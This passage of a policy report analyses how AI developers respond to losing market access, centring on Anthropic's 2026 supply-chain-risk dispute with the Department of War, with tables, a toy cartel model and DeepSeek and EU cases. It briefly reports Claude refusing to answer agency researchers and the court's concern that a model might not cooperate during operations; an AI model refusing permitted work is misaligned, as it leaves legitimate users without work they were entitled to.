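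| Meta | The EU code goes beyond the law; slowing American models would damage the US lead | Refused the code, rejected pacing, signed the accord | None that it worsened; says it delayed Muse for safety |
| xAI | Parts of the EU rules harm innovation, and the copyright terms go too far | Signed only the safety chapter, endorsed pacing, signed the accord | Grok investigation, with no clear link to the unsigned chapters |
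| Mistral | Companies needed more time before the AI Act applied | Asked for a delay, then signed the code in full | None; no published safety policy by December 2025 |
| Nvidia | A slowdown would hold back American AI | Rejected pacing, signed the accord | None |
| Google | EU rules could slow AI in Europe | Signed the code, endorsed pacing, signed the accord | None; continued to release models |
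| OpenAI | A cautious company may lose to reckless rivals | Signed the code, endorsed pacing, signed the accord | Paused training and held back a model after incidents |
| Anthropic | Rivals would carry on if it paused alone | Dropped its pledge to pause, then called for pacing and signed the accord | Weaker written pledge in February; training delay of at least six weeks from November |

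## What developers do when they lose access to a market

Anthropic signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, four days after a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) could keep the company out of its contracts. Whether a developer in that position cooperates less with the government probably depends on what it still has to lose and whether it could win the customer back.

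### A threat works only before it is carried out

A developer that sells in a market has a reason to obey whoever controls access to that market. Once it loses access, it no longer has that reason, unless it believes complying would let it return.

In the earlier cartel example, the entrant earned 4 a period by complying with an agreement, or 9 in the period when it cheated and 5 in each period after that. It valued each period's payoff at 0.9 of the one before, and did better by cheating. Now suppose it also sells in a market worth 2 a period, which a government closes to it one period after it cheats.

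| Invented case | Value of complying | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the market while it complies | 60 | 56 |
| Has lost the market for good | 40 | 54 |
| Regains the market after one period of compliance | 58 | 54 |

The threat of losing the market makes the entrant comply, but the threat stops working once the market is lost. If the government then offers readmission, the entrant would comply for up to three periods to get back in. A chance of slightly more than one in four that the government will keep its word is enough, provided the entrant finds out after one period and can still cheat then.

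The example assumes the government wants the developer to keep a safety agreement, but in the most important real case, the government wanted a developer to remove safety restrictions.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), their dispute began that autumn, when they discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

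Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, but it still would not let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Both remaining restrictions were only contractual, and Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or switch the model off.

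The department had worked under these restrictions for two years, but in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. An exception for Anthropic would have undermined that rule.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the government normally uses this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Although the label would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, Hegseth also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security and which he might use to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

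Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. He formalised the designation on 3 March under two procurement laws. According to CTV News, it was the first time the government had publicly applied it to an American company.

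The disputed $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. The district court in California suspended the wider measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the law behind this designation covers the risk of an adversary sabotaging a system, and that the government had no good evidence of such a risk.

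The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough under this second law that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation, even without bad intent. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation.

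Both pieces of evidence are weaker than they sound. The refusals involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The California court found it undisputed that, before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection to the operation. But a judge who needs to find only a reasonable fear of disruption may give such incidents more weight than one who is looking for signs of sabotage.

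On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse argued that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The second designation remains in force in the meantime, so Anthropic's victory in California protects it from the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, but not from exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

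### Rivals took the work

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September it expected to finish moving its classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

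In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone, and he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. OpenAI must have negotiated at least part of its deal before the designation, so Anthropic's punishment can't easily explain the terms OpenAI accepted, but Hegseth's January order could.

Some employees at the rival companies supported Anthropic instead of welcoming the opportunity. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that OpenAI and Google employees filed in a personal capacity.

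The replacement also makes it harder for Anthropic to return. In February Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the department needed months to move away from it. With each task the department gives to another supplier, it has less reason to offer Anthropic acceptable terms. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, was still calling the company a supply chain risk on 20 November. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two in the court record.

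### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic made its main concessions before it lost the business, when it gave up all but two of its restrictions. After the designation, it sued and kept those two. It said at the outset that no amount of punishment would change its position on them.

Anthropic also kept negotiating. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) confirmed that the company would go to court, but offered the department its models at nominal cost during the transition. The offer wasn't entirely voluntary, since Trump had threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful. But in April the company also briefed several agencies on its new Mythos model and gave government partners access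 to it.

Anthropic didn't need to find a new market, because it already had a large commercial business. Amodei said that the designation didn't affect the vast majority of its customers. Many still worried, and more than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic about the measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But Anthropic's November stock market listing raised more money than any before it, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors evidently thought the company could do without the Pentagon.

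The injunction blocked the contractor boycott within a month, which makes it harder to draw lessons about resilience. Anthropic's behaviour after that shows how a developer acts when it has lost one big customer. Anthropic might have conceded more if its other customers had left too.

Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development during the dispute. The rewritten policy took effect on 24 February, the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum and three days before the exclusion, so losing the market can't have caused the change. Pressure during the earlier negotiations could have contributed, but those talks were about how the military used Claude, not about when Anthropic should stop training models, and Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. Anthropic made its later decision to delay training while the exclusion was still in force, and there is no sign that losing the Pentagon as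 a customer made the company less careful.

### Whether giving in would have helped

A threat should work best when the target is sure that giving in will end it. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the measures by accepting the department's terms on 27 February. She based this on a filing in which the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. If that was the department's real concern, accepting the terms wouldn't have resolved it.

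One might object on the government's behalf that this isn't settled, because Hegseth implied the opposite when he delivered his ultimatum, and Michael was still seeking a deal a week later. Anthropic had to decide in February, without knowing what government lawyers would argue months later. It may well have believed that signing would save its business, but it still refused. In court it said that dropping the restrictions would "erode the very purpose" of the company.

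If so, the threat failed because of what the department asked for. It might have worked on a developer that cared less about the two restrictions, and that possibility worries some of the government's critics. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argued that companies won't adopt safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief for the government in the Washington case. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold critical technology or put conditions on it is an operational risk even if it means no harm.

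The department could have dealt with that risk by choosing another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The wider boycott did not give the military any more control over its own operations, but it did show other developers what they might lose by refusing publicly.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

The US government's export-control restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026, one of them Claude Fable 5, lasted only 18 days.

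A short suspension can give a developer a good reason to fix whatever officials object to, because it expects to be selling again within weeks. A permanent ban removes that reason. Anthropic's suspension lasted less than three weeks, but its length doesn't show whether Anthropic got back in by doing what officials wanted. Officials may have demanded stronger safeguards and got them, in which case the suspension worked quickly. But if they changed their minds for other reasons, Anthropic may have learned mainly that it needed more protection from them.

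The court review in its October draft bill would have provided some, although the Pentagon dispute could equally have prompted that proposal.

### Bans on Chinese models

DeepSeek has responded in different ways to exclusion in several countries. Italy's data protection authority blocked its app in January 2025, after the company claimed that European law didn't apply to it. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns. It then changed its privacy practices and returned to the app stores in late April. The regulator had asked for specific changes that DeepSeek could make without altering its models or ownership.

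OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy at the end of March 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority. It then improved its privacy notices, added age checks, and restored the service about four weeks later.

Other bans are much harder to resolve through compliance. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices on security grounds, and a Chinese company can't easily remove the suspicion that its government could demand its data. Such a company also has weaker legal protection than Anthropic. Judge Lin noted that most hostile foreign actors lack the due process rights Anthropic relied on. She also cited the case of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, in which the D.C. Circuit agreed that officials had made procedural errors in designating the company but left the designation in place while officials reconsidered it.

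DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, ten days before the Italian order, which suggests that Chinese developers did not adopt open weights in response to these bans. Open weights still make a ban less effective, because American companies can run the model on their own servers even where officials have banned the app. DeepSeek keeps some influence that way, though it earns little from copies that others run.

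Most bans on government devices also do not apply to private customers, and those customers may sometimes lobby against restrictions themselves. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which manages much US government purchasing, proposed limits on AI components from foreign-controlled companies in March 2026, then narrowed some of them in June after industry criticism.

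### The European Commission's power to restrict models

In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power under Article 93 of the AI Act to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

The procedure gives developers a clear chance to avoid exclusion. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers adequate commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This gives a developer more reason than Hegseth's ultimatum did to believe that a concession will preserve its market access.

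By the end of November the Commission hadn't publicly ordered any developer to restrict or withdraw a model, so nobody knows how a developer would respond to such an order.

### When exclusion changes behaviour

| Case | Way back into the market | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in Italy, 2023 | Specific privacy changes | Complied and returned |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Specific privacy changes | Complied and returned |
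| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Accepting that European law applied | Denied that it applied |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Dropping two restrictions, if that was enough | Sued and kept the restrictions |
| Chinese models on government devices | None that the developer controls | Kept serving other customers |

The two developers that complied had small, specific changes to make and could expect to return to the market soon afterwards. That fits the invented example, although privacy notices are a far smaller burden than a limit on training would be.

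Anthropic sued because it had legal rights to defend, enough money for a long case and a lot of business at stake. It also considered the department's terms unacceptable. A poorer developer with the same objection might have signed, and one that cared less about the restrictions probably would have. A lawsuit can also preserve some of the incentive to look trustworthy that exclusion would otherwise destroy, since the company may still hope to win its market back.

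Chinese developers have the least left to lose in the markets that exclude them, because a government that bars a company for its nationality can't use access to that market to reward it for safer models. They still have customers elsewhere who may care about safety, and their own government can punish them. None of these cases shows a developer breaking a safety agreement because it had lost a market.
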